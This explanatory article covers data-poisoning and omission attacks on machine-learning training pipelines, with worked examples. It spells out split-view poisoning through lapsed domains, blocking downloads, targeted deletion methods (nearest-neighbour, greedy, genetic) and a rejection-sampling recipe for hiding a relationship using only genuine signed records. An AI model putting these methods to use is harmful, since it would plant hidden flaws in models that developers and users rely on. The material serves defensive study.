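# Attacks on machine learning data pipelines: intercepting, blocking and tampering with training data

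## What path does training data take, and what can an attacker do along it?

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples. Developers gather training data, such as captioned photographs or emails sorted into spam and not spam, and run an algorithm that fits the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to patterns in the data. An attack on the data pipeline is deliberate interference with this data between its source and the learner, meaning the training process and the organisation that runs it. In the best-known form, data poisoning, the attacker adds false examples or alters real ones to make the model less accurate or give it a hidden flaw. An attacker may also stop some of the data from arriving.

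Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes to give the field a common vocabulary. Most poisoning research since 2006 assumes that the attacker can already change the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point to hundreds of such papers and observe that they don't address how the bad data would get in. Answering that question requires tracing the path data takes to the training set.

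### From a web page to a training run

Suppose a birdwatcher puts a captioned photograph of a heron on her own website. She controls the file, and so, less visibly, do the company that hosts the site and whoever holds the domain name. Carlini and colleagues explain that domain names are leased for short periods, never permanently owned, and that anyone can take over a name when its fee goes unpaid.

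Next, a dataset maintainer runs a crawler, which records the photograph's address and extracts the caption from the page's code. LAION-5B, a well-known public dataset, consists of five billion of these address and caption pairs. It does not contain the pictures, which would take up several hundred terabytes. Maintainers of these "distributed" datasets leave the pictures where they are because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. The maintainer therefore controls the list and the captions but not the heron photograph, which is still under the birdwatcher's control.

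Carlini and colleagues write the dataset as a set of *N* pairs (*url*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ), each of which the maintainer recorded at time *t*ᵢ. A client, the person or company that wants to train on the data, fetches each image at a later time *t*ᵢ′. The list does not fix what the address will return then, so an attacker can swap the image in between and give the client something the maintainer never saw. This attack is called split-view poisoning.

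Clients often download training data with a tool that a third party wrote and maintains. Every request crosses the client's own network, the networks of one or more internet providers and the host's network. Anyone who controls a point on that route, such as a router or a wireless link, can become an on-path attacker.

The downloader typically shrinks and re-encodes the images and packs them into large archive files on the learner's own disks or in rented cloud storage. Any employee or program with write permission can alter these files, as can the cloud provider if there is one. A data loader later reads the archives, shuffles the examples and passes them in batches to the training algorithm, which adjusts the model's parameters after each batch. Downloaders and loaders commonly skip files they cannot fetch or decode. They have to tolerate missing files because a significant fraction of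 the links in any such dataset stop working over the years, so an image that an attacker has blocked looks like any other dead link.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, distinguishes between learners who run their own training on data from outside sources and those who send their data to a contractor for training. The contractor can do what it likes with the data. The customer can test the returned model's accuracy on examples it withheld, but never learns for certain which data the contractor used.

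Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, are centralised datasets. A curator saves the content itself and periodically publishes a snapshot, and later changes to the original page don't affect that snapshot. Companies also pay people to write or rate examples, and some collect data from their users' devices. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that in most cases no single entity controls all the data used to train a large model, and that the usual picture of trusted data inside a company perimeter fits badly.

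### Five actions

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has long asked protocol designers to assume that an attacker can read any packet, and can remove, change or forge packets without detection, as quoted in Arkko and Farrell's *RFC 3552 additions* (2020). The IETF's *Add initial threat model to security considerations*, a proposed text for the encrypted transport protocol QUIC, adds that an on-path attacker can also delay and reorder packets. The same actions are possible on images, captions, database rows and labels at every stage of the pipeline.

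| Action | What happens to the training data | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The attacker observes or copies it; the learner receives it unchanged | Confidentiality |
| Blocking | Some of it never reaches the learner; what does arrive is genuine | Availability of the data |
| Delaying or reordering | Genuine data arrives late or in another sequence | Availability, where lateness matters; integrity, where order matters |
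| Altering | An existing example or label changes | Integrity |
| Inserting | A false example joins the genuine ones | Integrity |

Confidentiality means that outsiders do not learn the data, and availability means that those entitled to the data can get it when they need it. Rescorla and Korver, in a draft of the IETF's guide to writing about security, define integrity as receiving the same data the sender sent. In their example of a letter, pen marks are hard to remove from paper, so the recipient can be fairly sure that no words have been erased, though a forger could add some or cut the page short. On their account, removing part of a message is an integrity problem. Removing the whole message is different because the recipient has nothing to examine.

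Where blocking belongs in the table therefore depends on what counts as the message. If the message is the entire dataset, removing one heron image corrupts it. If each image is a separate message, as is mostly the case with large web datasets, the remaining images are all intact and none of them shows that one is missing.

Delaying data can also have the same effect as blocking it, since an image that arrives after a training run has started is useless for that run. The order in which data arrives can matter too, because most training algorithms update the model one batch at a time.

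Reading training data doesn't change the model, but it can help an attacker prepare later attacks. With a public list like LAION's, an attacker doesn't need to eavesdrop and can simply search the captions for herons and see which domains host the pictures. Reading gains the attacker more when the data is private. Vassilev and colleagues note that access to the training data can be crucial for stronger attacks even when the attacker can't modify it. They cite Koh and Liang, who constructed poisoned examples using influence functions, a statistical method for finding the training examples that most affect a given prediction. The same method would presumably help an attacker choose which examples to block.

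### Interception and availability

Intercepting a message can mean stopping it or only reading it. In the network literature, the word also leaves unclear whether the data was changed. *Confidentiality Threat Model* (Barnes, 2015) defines a passive attack as one that accesses a data flow without modifying it and an active attack as one that modifies the flow, but adds that some passive attacks involve active interception and changes to devices. For example, an eavesdropper who reprograms a router to copy traffic is still passive in this sense. It is safest to use "interception" for the attacker's position, a point between source and learner from which they could read, withhold or change data, and to name the action separately.

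"Availability" causes worse confusion, because network engineers and poisoning researchers use it for nearly opposite things. To a network engineer, an attack on availability cuts off supply. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines*, the published version of the IETF guide, list denial of service under the security of systems, separately from passive and active attacks on messages. Poisoning researchers mean the availability of a working model. Cinà and colleagues describe an "availability attack" as one in which the attacker injects or perturbs training examples so that the model makes enough mistakes on ordinary inputs to be effectively useless. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, use the term in the same way, as a synonym for an untargeted attack.

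An early case shows how far apart the senses are. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack by Nelson and others on spam filters, in which the spam contained long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter learned from these messages and began to flag genuine mail as spam. Every message in this "availability" attack reached the learner, and the attack would have failed otherwise. (Cinà and colleagues do mention one variant, sponge poisoning, which slows the model's predictions and so comes closer to the engineer's meaning.)

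"Integrity" also means different things for data and for models. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation of a model as forcing it to produce outputs that suit the attacker. Suppose an attacker blocks every picture of a heron in flight, without altering any data, and the model consequently mistakes flying herons for cranes, as the attacker wished. That would be an attack on the availability of the data and on the integrity of the model.

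### What hashes, signatures and encrypted connections guarantee

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of the heron picture changes the string, and for a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A client that has the right hash from a trustworthy source can compute the hash of its own download and compare the two. A match means that the bytes are the same, but not that the picture was genuine when the maintainer computed the hash. The check is worthless if the attacker can replace the hash along with the file.

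Vassilev and colleagues recommend checking web downloads against published hashes as a basic safeguard. Carlini and colleagues proposed the same check to the maintainers of ten datasets, and six of the datasets adopted it. Carlini and colleagues also note that websites re-encode, resize and crop images for harmless reasons, and any of these changes makes the hash check fail. A client that discards every image that fails therefore loses good data. It also lets an attacker remove an image from the training set by altering one byte of it.

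A digital signature also links a file to a signer. The maintainer signs the file, or more often its hash, with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. The signature is still valid if the maintainer unknowingly signs a poisoned picture, or if someone steals the key and signs with it.

An encrypted connection, such as one to an "https" address, protects data in transit. People along the route cannot read the data, the receiver detects any change to it, and a certificate ties the far end to its domain name. Cryptography is attractive because it protects data without depending on the security of the network in between (Bellovin, 2003, *Security Mechanisms for the Internet*). But the protection stops at the two ends. If the birdwatcher's domain has a new owner who serves a different picture, the connection delivers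 that picture unaltered. The IETF normally assumes that the attacker has compromised neither end, but Arkko and Farrell doubt that a threat model limited to the channel still matches reality.

None of the three guarantees that data arrives. An example is the QUIC handshake, the exchange that opens a connection. After the first messages, keys protect the rest of the handshake, and an on-path attacker can no longer make it fail by forging packets. The attacker can still drop packets until the attempt times out, according to the IETF text. *QUIC*, the finished standard (Iyengar and Thomson, 2021), includes availability among the protocol's aims, but only "in a range of deployment circumstances".

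Within a single encrypted connection, the receiver will notice if a piece is missing, because the pieces carry protected sequence numbers. But if the whole fetch fails, the downloader moves on to the next address and has no file whose hash or signature it could check. The learner can detect this loss only with a completeness check, which compares what arrived with a separate record of what should have arrived.

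### Describing the attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. Cinà and colleagues build theirs from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Vassilev and colleagues add to these the stage of learning at which the attack takes place. For a pipeline, it helps to split capability into position, permissions and budget, because two attackers with the same goal can differ in all three.

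An attacker's goal includes the kind of harm and how precise it is, meaning whether the errors should affect any input or only chosen ones, and whether any wrong answer will do or only a particular one. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send the model queries. White-box attackers are often unrealistic, but researchers study them as the worst case. Position is the attacker's place in the pipeline, and permissions are the actions that place allows.

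An attacker's budget may mean money, time, or the share of the training data they can affect. What counts as a small share has shifted a great deal. Cinà and colleagues count poisoning up to 10% of the training set as small, whereas Carlini and colleagues cite attacks on uncurated web data that worked, for certain purposes, at 0.001%.

In the split-view attack described by Carlini and colleagues, for example, the attacker wants to make the trained model misbehave on a chosen input. The attacker needs the published list of addresses and ownership of lapsed domain names on it, but no inside help. They can replace images but can't change captions or add addresses to the list. Some earlier attacks that succeeded with very little data assumed control of captions too, so their success rates may not apply here. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images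 if the dataset holds the 400 million its name suggests. The attack also assumes that the victim doesn't check hashes.

The operator of a wireless router in the client's office needs no money and sits on the path of every download, but can only block or delay data when the connection is encrypted. The domain owner can do both as well, since a server can always return an error or nothing at all. Someone who can alter data can usually withhold it too, but the reverse is often not true.

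### Where omission fits in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attackers of predictive systems. The most relevant here is "training data control", which they define as taking control of a subset of the training data "by inserting or modifying training samples". That definition does not mention blocking or deleting, and their sections on poisoning describe no attack that works by leaving data out. Their glossary defines data poisoning more broadly, as any attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, and a generous reading of that could include omission.

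Reordering fits the taxonomy slightly better. Another of the six capabilities is control of the source code, including the random number generator, which normally determines the order in which a loader shuffles its examples. The taxonomy excludes attacks on the platforms where AI systems run, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity. Deleting archive files from a cloud store would presumably also be left to cybersecurity, where people focus on the lost files rather than on what a model learns from the remaining ones.

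Like the taxonomy, the academic surveys make no room for attacks that remove data. Zhao and colleagues divide poisoning into changes to labels, changes to inputs, and changes to both, with wholly invented examples in the last group. Cinà and colleagues write the poisoned training set as *D*′ = *D* ∪ *D*ₚ, the clean examples together with the attacker's, and express the attack as two nested problems. The learner picks the parameters θ\* that minimise its training loss on *D*′, and the attacker, anticipating this, picks the perturbation δ of the poisoned examples that maximises the resulting model's error on clean validation data. The attacker searches over what to add, and no term represents the examples the attacker removes. An omission attack would need *D*′ = *D* \ *S*, where *S* is the set of removed examples, and a search over *S*. Theorists who model contaminated data do treat removal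 as a separate case, and its absence from the taxonomy and the surveys is no evidence that it is harmless.

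## How does removing data differ from altering it in theory?

Statistical theories of contaminated data go back to the 1960s. They treat training examples as independent draws from a probability distribution *P*, which gives a probability to every possible example, such as a picture of a heron in flight captioned "heron". An attacker changes *P* into another distribution *Q*, and the learner draws its examples from *Q* instead. The attacker can affect at most a fraction η (eta) of the data.

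### Adding, removing and replacing

In additive contamination, the learner receives data from *Q* = (1 − η)*P* + η*N*, where *P* is the distribution of genuine data and *N* is any distribution the attacker chooses. A share η of the data is fake, and the rest is a fair sample of the genuine data. This is also called Huber contamination, after Peter Huber, who introduced it.

In subtractive contamination, the attacker discards a share η of *P* and the learner draws from what remains. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, write this as *P* conditioned on an event of probability 1 − η. The remaining probabilities have to add up to one again, so each of them is divided by 1 − η. For every example *x*, then,

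*Q*(*x*) ≤ *P*(*x*) / (1 − η).

*Similarity of samples and trimming* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2012) uses this inequality as the definition, which also allows the attacker to remove only some of the examples of one kind. Removal can produce every distribution that satisfies the inequality and no others. The attacker can reach a given *Q* by rejection sampling, which keeps each example *x* with probability (1 − η)*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*).

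General contamination allows the attacker both to remove data and to add it. The attacker may choose any *Q* within total variation distance η of *P*, meaning that the probability of any set of examples differs by at most η between *P* and *Q*. This amounts to removing a share η of the data and replacing it with the same amount of anything else.

The inequality for removal implies that an attacker can completely erase any group of examples that makes up a share of η or less. It also implies that any example with probability zero under *P* still has probability zero under *Q*. Removal therefore cannot add new examples, so it cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger appears nowhere in the genuine examples.

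An attacker may still exploit a pattern already in the data. Suppose 2% of the photographs carry a certain watermark and half of those show cranes. Removing the other half, 1% of the dataset, leaves a watermark that appears only on cranes, and the model may learn to treat it as a sign of a crane. But the attacker can't choose the watermark freely or make it much more common. Removing 10% of the dataset (η = 10%) raises any group's share by a factor of at most 1.11, and doubling a group's share requires removing 50%.

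### A worked example

In a dataset of 1,000 examples, 300 of them positive, an attacker with η = 10% can remove 100 positives, which lowers the share of positives to 200 out of 900, or 22.2%. Removing 100 negatives raises it to 300 out of 900, or 33.3%. An attacker who adds fakes until they make up 10% of the data (about 111 fakes if all 1,000 genuine examples stay in) can bring the share to between 27% and 37%, because genuine positives make up 27% of the data and the fakes can add up to 10 percentage points. An attacker who replaces 100 examples can get the share down to 20% or up to 40%. The table also gives the ranges for a smaller group.

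| Attack at η = 10% | Possible share of a 30% group | Possible share of a 5% group |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 22.2% to 33.3% | 0% to 5.6% |
| Addition | 27% to 37% | 4.5% to 14.5% |
| Replacement | 20% to 40% | 0% to 15% |

Removing data works well for making a minority group rarer but poorly for making it more common, and the reverse is true of adding data. An attacker who can only add examples can dilute the 5% group or surround it with contradictory fakes, but the genuine examples remain in the data for any learner that can pick them out.

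### Choosing between two possibilities

Whether removal is worse than addition depends on what the learner has to find out. Suppose the true share of positives is known to be either 30% or 40%, and the learner only has to determine which. If an attacker removes 10% of the data (η = 10%), taking only negatives in the first case and only positives in the second, the learner receives 33.3% positives either way, so more data doesn't help. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues proved the general rule that removing a share η from each of two distributions can make them identical exactly when their total variation distance is at most η. A similar calculation shows that, at 10%, addition can make two shares look the same if they are up to 11.1 points apart, and replacement can do so if they are up to 20 points apart.

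For this task, removal is slightly weaker than addition and about half as strong as replacement. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog proved a similar result for any two known candidate distributions in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026). They compared the number of examples a learner needs to keep the sum of its two error rates below a fixed level such as 1/10. Up to constant factors, the learner needs at least as many examples under removal at a rate just above η as under addition at η, and at least as many under removal at just above 2η as under replacement at η.

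They also found that the number of examples needed can jump sharply when η rises slightly. A test tuned to a slightly underestimated η can fail outright, with error rates that sum to nearly 1, which is barely better than guessing. This could be a problem for anyone who trains on web data, because so many links are dead for reasons unrelated to any attack that the learner has little idea what η is.

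### Why learnability survives addition but not removal

Removal can be far more damaging when there are more possibilities to choose from. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that must estimate the whole of *P*. The learner knows that *P* belongs to some class of distributions, such as all bell curves, and must produce an estimate within a distance ε of *P* with high probability. The class is learnable if some finite number of examples is enough for every *P* in it. It is robustly learnable if, under contamination at rate η, the learner can still bring its error down to αη + ε for some constant α, so that the error caused by the attack grows at most in proportion to η.

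Ben-David and colleagues proved that every learnable class is robust to additive contamination, with α = 3. But they constructed a learnable class that is not robust to removal for any value of α. They also proved that any class that is robust to removal is robust to general contamination, where the attacker can both add and remove examples, though with a larger constant, 2α + 4.

The counterexample relies on a rare example that identifies the distribution. Each distribution in the class has a parameter *j*. A share 1 − 1/*j* of draws give the same uninformative blank point. Nearly all the others come uniformly from a list, which can be any finite set of items. The rest, a share 1/*g*(*j*) of all draws, give an "indicator" point that appears only in that distribution and so identifies its list. The function *g* must grow faster than *j*, as *j*² does.

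Without an attacker, the learner waits for the indicator, which identifies the distribution exactly. If the indicator doesn't appear, *j* is probably large, and the learner can answer "always blank" with an error of only 1/*j*.

An attacker who removes a share 1/*g*(*j*) of the data can erase the indicator. The learner then has to work out the list from the items it receives, and since lists can be arbitrarily long, no fixed number of examples is enough. Its error remains roughly 1/(8*j*). With *g*(*j*) = *j*² and *j* = 1,000, the attacker removes one example in a million and causes an error of about 125 in a million. The ratio of error to data removed is about *j*/8, which grows without limit as *j* increases, so no constant α can bound it.

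Addition doesn't have this effect because the attacker can insert false indicators but can't remove the real one. The learner in the proof makes an estimate from every large subset of its data, at least one of which contains no fakes. It then uses a standard statistical procedure to pick an estimate that fits well.

The setting is far from practical. Going through every subset would take an impossible amount of computing, and Ben-David and colleagues deliberately ignore computing time. They built the class for the proof, and it requires infinitely many possible examples. The separation disappears in ordinary classification, where the learner assigns labels to inputs. There, any class of functions learnable from clean data is also learnable from contaminated data, if computing time doesn't matter. Even within distribution learning, Ben-David and colleagues found that classes learnable under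 pure differential privacy, a strict limit on how much any single example may influence the result, are robust to removal as well as addition. Approximate differential privacy, a common weaker version, gives no such guarantee for removal.

The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee against removal, but doesn't show that any particular model is vulnerable. It suggests looking for vulnerabilities in questions whose answers depend on only a handful of examples in the dataset. For example, blocking a website may matter a great deal if it has the only correctly named photographs of a rare heron, but probably won't if it is one of thousands with pictures of the common grey heron.

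### When the attacker sees the data first

So far the attacker has had to choose *Q* before the learner draws any examples. Theorists call such an attacker oblivious. An adaptive attacker sees the drawn examples before deciding what to change. Someone who buys a lapsed domain and takes down all its pictures without seeing the rest of the dataset is close to oblivious. An employee who reads through the finished archive before deleting files is adaptive.

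*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of why it matters whether an attacker can see the data before altering it. An algorithm counts the heads in a long series of fair coin flips and answers "yes" if the count is a multiple of 100. An oblivious attacker can bias the coin, but the answer will still be "yes" about 1% of the time. An adaptive attacker can look at the count and alter a few flips to get whichever answer they want.

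Most useful algorithms are less brittle. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that adaptivity gives the attacker essentially no advantage against statistical query algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages. They also proved that subsampling can protect any algorithm against additive contamination. The learner collects a larger dataset than it needs and trains on a random part of it, so an attacker who tailored their changes to the whole dataset can't predict which examples the learner will use. Blanc, Lange and colleagues left removal as an open problem.

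In a paper that first appeared in 2024, Blanc and Valiant settled how adaptive attackers compare with oblivious ones for removal and every other standard type of contamination. If an algorithm needs *n* examples against an oblivious attacker, subsampling from a pool of order *n*⁴(ln *d*)²/ε⁴ is enough against an adaptive one, where ε is the difference in behaviour the learner will tolerate and *d* is the number of things the attacker can do to each example. For removal, *d* is 2, because the attacker can only keep or delete an example. They conclude that keeping a dataset secret does not make it much more robust, and they recommend that practitioners try subsampling even if they don't know what kind of attacker they face. The guarantee requires a lot of data, since *n*⁴ alone is a trillion when *n* is 1,000.

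Part of that increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider a learner that must estimate how many different items there are in a collection of up to *m*, all equally common. The learner needs roughly √*m* examples against oblivious removal and roughly *m* against adaptive removal. For a million items, ignoring logarithmic factors, that means a thousand examples and a million, respectively. This is presumably because a small sample indicates the size of a collection mainly through repeats, which an attacker who sees the sample can delete.

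The positive result for addition also fails when the attacker is adaptive. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) proved that the class with the indicator points is not robustly learnable when an attacker can intercept the examples and look at them before adding more. In their proof, the attacker uses addition to get the effect of removal. Suppose the learner has to tell world A from world B, and an attacker who removes examples could reduce a sample from either world to the same core. An attacker who can only add takes a sample from A and adds the examples that would have been removed from a sample from B. If the sample comes from B, they add the examples that would have been removed from a sample from A. In both cases the learner gets the core plus both sets of extra examples, so it cannot tell the worlds apart. The attacker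 has to see the sample because the added examples must match its core.

This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, which doesn't cover the indicator class because *d*, for additions, is the number of possible examples, and that class has infinitely many. Lechner and colleagues describe their problem as "somewhat contrived". The theorem does apply to real files, which are finite, but ln *d* grows with the number of bits in a file, and a one-megabyte photograph has eight million bits. An attacker who can read a dataset of photographs before adding to it may therefore have a real advantage over one who can't, at any practical dataset size.

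### Malicious and nasty noise

Many attackers can both remove and add examples, and it matters whether they choose which ones to replace. Classification theory has two standard models of such attackers. Under malicious noise, each example independently comes under the attacker's control with probability η, and the attacker may replace only those examples. Under nasty noise, the attacker sees the entire dataset and chooses which examples to corrupt, about a fraction η of them. Statisticians call nearly the same model strong contamination. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) defines it as an attacker inspecting the *n* samples, removing up to η*n* of them and replacing them with arbitrary points.

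In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of noise by the attacker's control over removal. A nasty attacker chooses which examples to remove and then adds false ones, while a malicious attacker can, roughly speaking, only add, because chance decides which genuine examples drop out.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues proved that nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise for learners that must work on any mix of inputs. Removing correctly labelled examples changes which inputs appear but leaves the remaining labels correct, and these learners must already handle any mix. For example, a learner with 5% error under 1% malicious noise can be converted into one with about 6% error under 1% nasty noise.

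The result is very different when the learner only has to work for one known mix of inputs and must run in a reasonable time. For any factor *r*, however large, there is a learning problem that an efficient learner can solve under malicious noise at some rate η, while under nasty noise at rate η/*r* no efficient learner gets even 51% of answers right. (The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does.)

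In one constructed learning problem, some examples reveal the bits of a secret code, each repeated many times, and the learner needs the code to predict the labels of all the other examples. A malicious attacker can add an example that gives a bit the wrong value, but the genuine example remains and contradicts it. The learner can then treat that bit as missing, and the code is designed to be recoverable even with many bits missing. A nasty attacker can replace the genuine example with the false one, which leaves no contradiction to detect. Because the valid codes consist mostly of zeros, the attacker can turn all the ones into zeros by changing relatively few examples, and the learner then receives all zeros whatever the code was.

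This problem is artificial, like the class with indicator points. The separation also depends on limited computing power, unlike the one between addition and removal in distribution learning. A learner with unlimited time could search for the function that agrees with the most examples, and its error would stay proportional to η under both kinds of noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues found that for learners that ignore contradictory examples, the gap in tolerable noise shrinks to a factor of about two, because an attacker who can only add examples needs one fake to cancel a genuine example and another to replace it.

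Contradictions are useful evidence of tampering outside such artificial problems too. If an attacker adds a copy of the heron photograph with the caption "crane", someone may notice that the dataset contains one picture with two captions. If the attacker replaces the original caption instead, there is no contradiction to notice unless another copy with that caption survives elsewhere.

### Average error and real models

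The robustness guarantees in these theorems limit the learner's error over the whole distribution. Suppose flying herons make up 1% of the images, and an attacker who only cares about flying herons removes all of them. If the model then gets every flying heron wrong and everything else right, the attack has fully succeeded, but the model's error is only 1%, well within a guarantee that the error stays proportional to η.

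A model with a backdoor can also be nearly perfect on average, because inputs with the attacker's trigger have almost no probability under *P*. The theorem on additive robustness therefore offers no protection against attacks that poison a tiny fraction of the data, such as those that Carlini and colleagues cite.

The theorems also don't describe how companies train neural networks. The learners in the positive results search through subsets or candidate functions on a computationally infeasible scale, so a real training run may do worse against added data than the theorems guarantee. It may also do much better against removal than in the worst case, because real datasets contain many near-duplicates. The contamination models generally treat the data as an unordered collection, as Lechner and colleagues state, so they don't cover attacks that delay or reorder examples.

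The comparisons between kinds of contamination mostly assume the same or nearly the same η, but real attackers may be able to contaminate very different fractions of the data depending on the method. A router operator who can't alter encrypted downloads may still be able to block a large share of them. In the worked example, an attacker who removes 25% of the data can move the 30% group's share anywhere between 6.7% and 40%, a range that includes every share the attacker could produce by replacing 10%.

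## How much harm can omission alone do?

The theorems on contaminated data describe the worst that an attacker could do to some learner. They don't cover what happens when someone deletes examples from an ordinary dataset, which few researchers have tried. In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (2021), Barash, Farchi and colleagues could find only one earlier attack that worked purely by leaving data out, which was also theirs.

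### Making a model misjudge one example

The attacker in this work wants the model to misclassify one particular example, the target (for example, to label a certain photograph of a heron as a crane). The attacker can read the whole training set and delete up to *k* examples, but can't change the target or the remaining examples. Barash and colleagues capped *k* at the square root of the number of training examples, so the share of the data that the attacker can delete shrinks as the dataset grows. It is 5% of 400 examples (20 deletions), 2% of 2,500 (50 deletions) and less than 0.5% of 50,000.

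They tried three ways of choosing what to delete. The nearest-neighbour method removes the *k* examples most similar to the target, skipping any that already belong to the class the attacker wants. For the heron photograph, that means deleting the heron pictures that look most like it and keeping the crane pictures. The attacker usually needs only a measure of similarity, and no knowledge of the learner's model.

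The greedy method retrains a model without each example in turn to find which single deletion most lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. It permanently deletes that example and repeats the search on the remaining examples until it has used up the deletion budget. With 400 examples and 20 deletions, this takes about 7,800 training runs.

The genetic method starts with two random sets of *k* candidates for deletion. It mixes them into new sets, swaps in a few random examples, and keeps the two sets whose removal most raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.

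Barash and colleagues attacked nine kinds of learner, from decision trees to image-recognition networks. They used artificial points on a plane, handwritten digits (MNIST), film reviews (IMDB) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The attacker knew the learner's exact configuration in the white-box tests, but had to plan the attack with a substitute model or no model at all in the black-box tests. The table shows some of the results.

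| Data | Learner | Attacker's knowledge | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two classes | Small neural network | White-box | Genetic | 100% |
| Film reviews | Convolutional network | White-box | Genetic | 80% |
| Artificial points | Naive Bayes | White-box | Genetic | 58% |
| Digits, two classes | Small neural network | Black-box | Nearest neighbour | 45% |
| Digits, two classes | Small neural network | Black-box | Genetic | 27% |
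| Photographs | ResNet-18 | Black-box | Nearest neighbour | 25% |
| Photographs | MobileNetV2 | Black-box | Nearest neighbour | 15% |
| Photographs | VGG11 | Black-box | Nearest neighbour | 14% |

The model's overall accuracy barely changed in any of the experiments, so a learner who only checked accuracy would have noticed nothing.

The genetic method's success against the small neural network fell from 100% to 27% when the attacker planned the deletions using a network with 8 neurons per layer but the real network had 16. The deletions it finds seem closely fitted to one model. The cruder nearest-neighbour method did better in that case because it doesn't depend on a model.

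Barash and colleagues compared their results for the photographs with a published benchmark of poisoning attacks. The benchmark attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on average against MobileNetV2 and VGG11, and omission succeeded 14.5% of the time. Omission was at least competitive with other kinds of poisoning under these conditions, although all the attacks usually failed.

These datasets are small, and the deletions remove a larger share of one class than of the whole dataset. Each digit experiment used 200 images of each of two digits, and the 20 images deleted by the nearest-neighbour method all show the same digit, which is 10% of that class. For the photographs, the method could delete up to 20% of a class. The square root of five billion, the size of LAION-5B, is about 71,000, or 0.0014% of the dataset. These experiments don't show whether deleting so small a share would be enough.

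Barash and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. The attacker picks a region around the target that contains genuine examples of the wrong class, and deletes every other example in it. If those wrong-class examples make up a larger share of all the data than the learner's error rate on what remains, the learner must give the wrong label to much of the region. The theorem guarantees wrong labels somewhere in the region, but not at the target. It also implies that the attack should be hard against a heron photograph that resembles no crane pictures, because no suitable region surrounds it and deletion can't create one.

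### When every record is signed

An attacker who can alter data would rarely just delete it, so omission matters most when alteration is impossible or too easy to catch. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) considers sensors that sign each record they produce, so that anyone who wants to interfere with the records later can only withhold some of them. The paper calls this threat adversarial missingness. The attacker is a data provider who has the complete dataset and passes on only part of it. An auditor may check that the resulting model is plausible, for example by comparing it with data from an independent source.

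The attack takes advantage of the way learners handle gaps, which are common in most real datasets. Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Suppose volunteers weigh herons at several lakes and write down the results:

- If rain smudges some of the weights haphazardly, they are missing completely at random. The rest are still a fair sample.
- If the scale at one lake often breaks, and the records say which lake each bird came from, the weights are missing at random. The name is confusing, because it means that the chance of a gap depends only on things the learner can see. The learner can correct for it by comparing birds from the same lake.
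- If the scales can't register a bird above two kilograms, the weights are missing not at random. The chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. The average of the recorded weights is then too low, and the records don't show by how much.

Most methods with proven guarantees need one of the first two conditions to hold, and the learner generally can't tell from the data whether either does. An attacker can deliberately create the third condition.

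### Rejection sampling, step by step

Koyuncu and colleagues studied causal structure learning, in which a program infers from data which variables cause which and draws the result as a graph with arrows. Their attacker wants to delete an arrow. One of their methods is rejection sampling, the procedure by which an attacker who can only remove data can reach any distribution open to them. It works as follows:

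1. The attacker chooses a false distribution *Q* that lacks the relationship they want to hide but otherwise stays close to the true distribution *P*.
2. For each possible record *x*, they calculate the ratio *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), which is above 1 for records that are more common in the false distribution than in the true one.
3. They find the largest of these ratios, Λ (lambda).
4. They pass on each record with probability *Q*(*x*)/(Λ*P*(*x*)) and withhold it otherwise.

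A record *x* appears with probability *P*(*x*) and passes with the probability in step 4. Multiplying the two gives *Q*(*x*)/Λ, so the records that pass follow the distribution *Q*. They make up 1/Λ of the data, and the attacker withholds the remaining 1 − 1/Λ.

For example, suppose sensors at 1,000 wetlands record whether the water is clean and whether herons are present, and a polluter wants to hide the connection. Both answers are yes in 35% of the records and no in another 35%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 15%. In the false distribution, each of the four combinations makes up 25%.

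| Clean water, herons | True records | Ratio *Q*/*P* | Chance of passing | Records passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 350 | 0.71 | 43% | 150 |
| No, no | 350 | 0.71 | 43% | 150 |
| Yes, no | 150 | 1.67 | 100% | 150 |
| No, yes | 150 | 1.67 | 100% | 150 |

In the true data, 70% of clean wetlands and 30% of dirty ones have herons. In the data the learner receives, both figures are 50%, so clean water appears to make no difference. All 600 records are genuine and have valid signatures. Collecting a million records in the same way would only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

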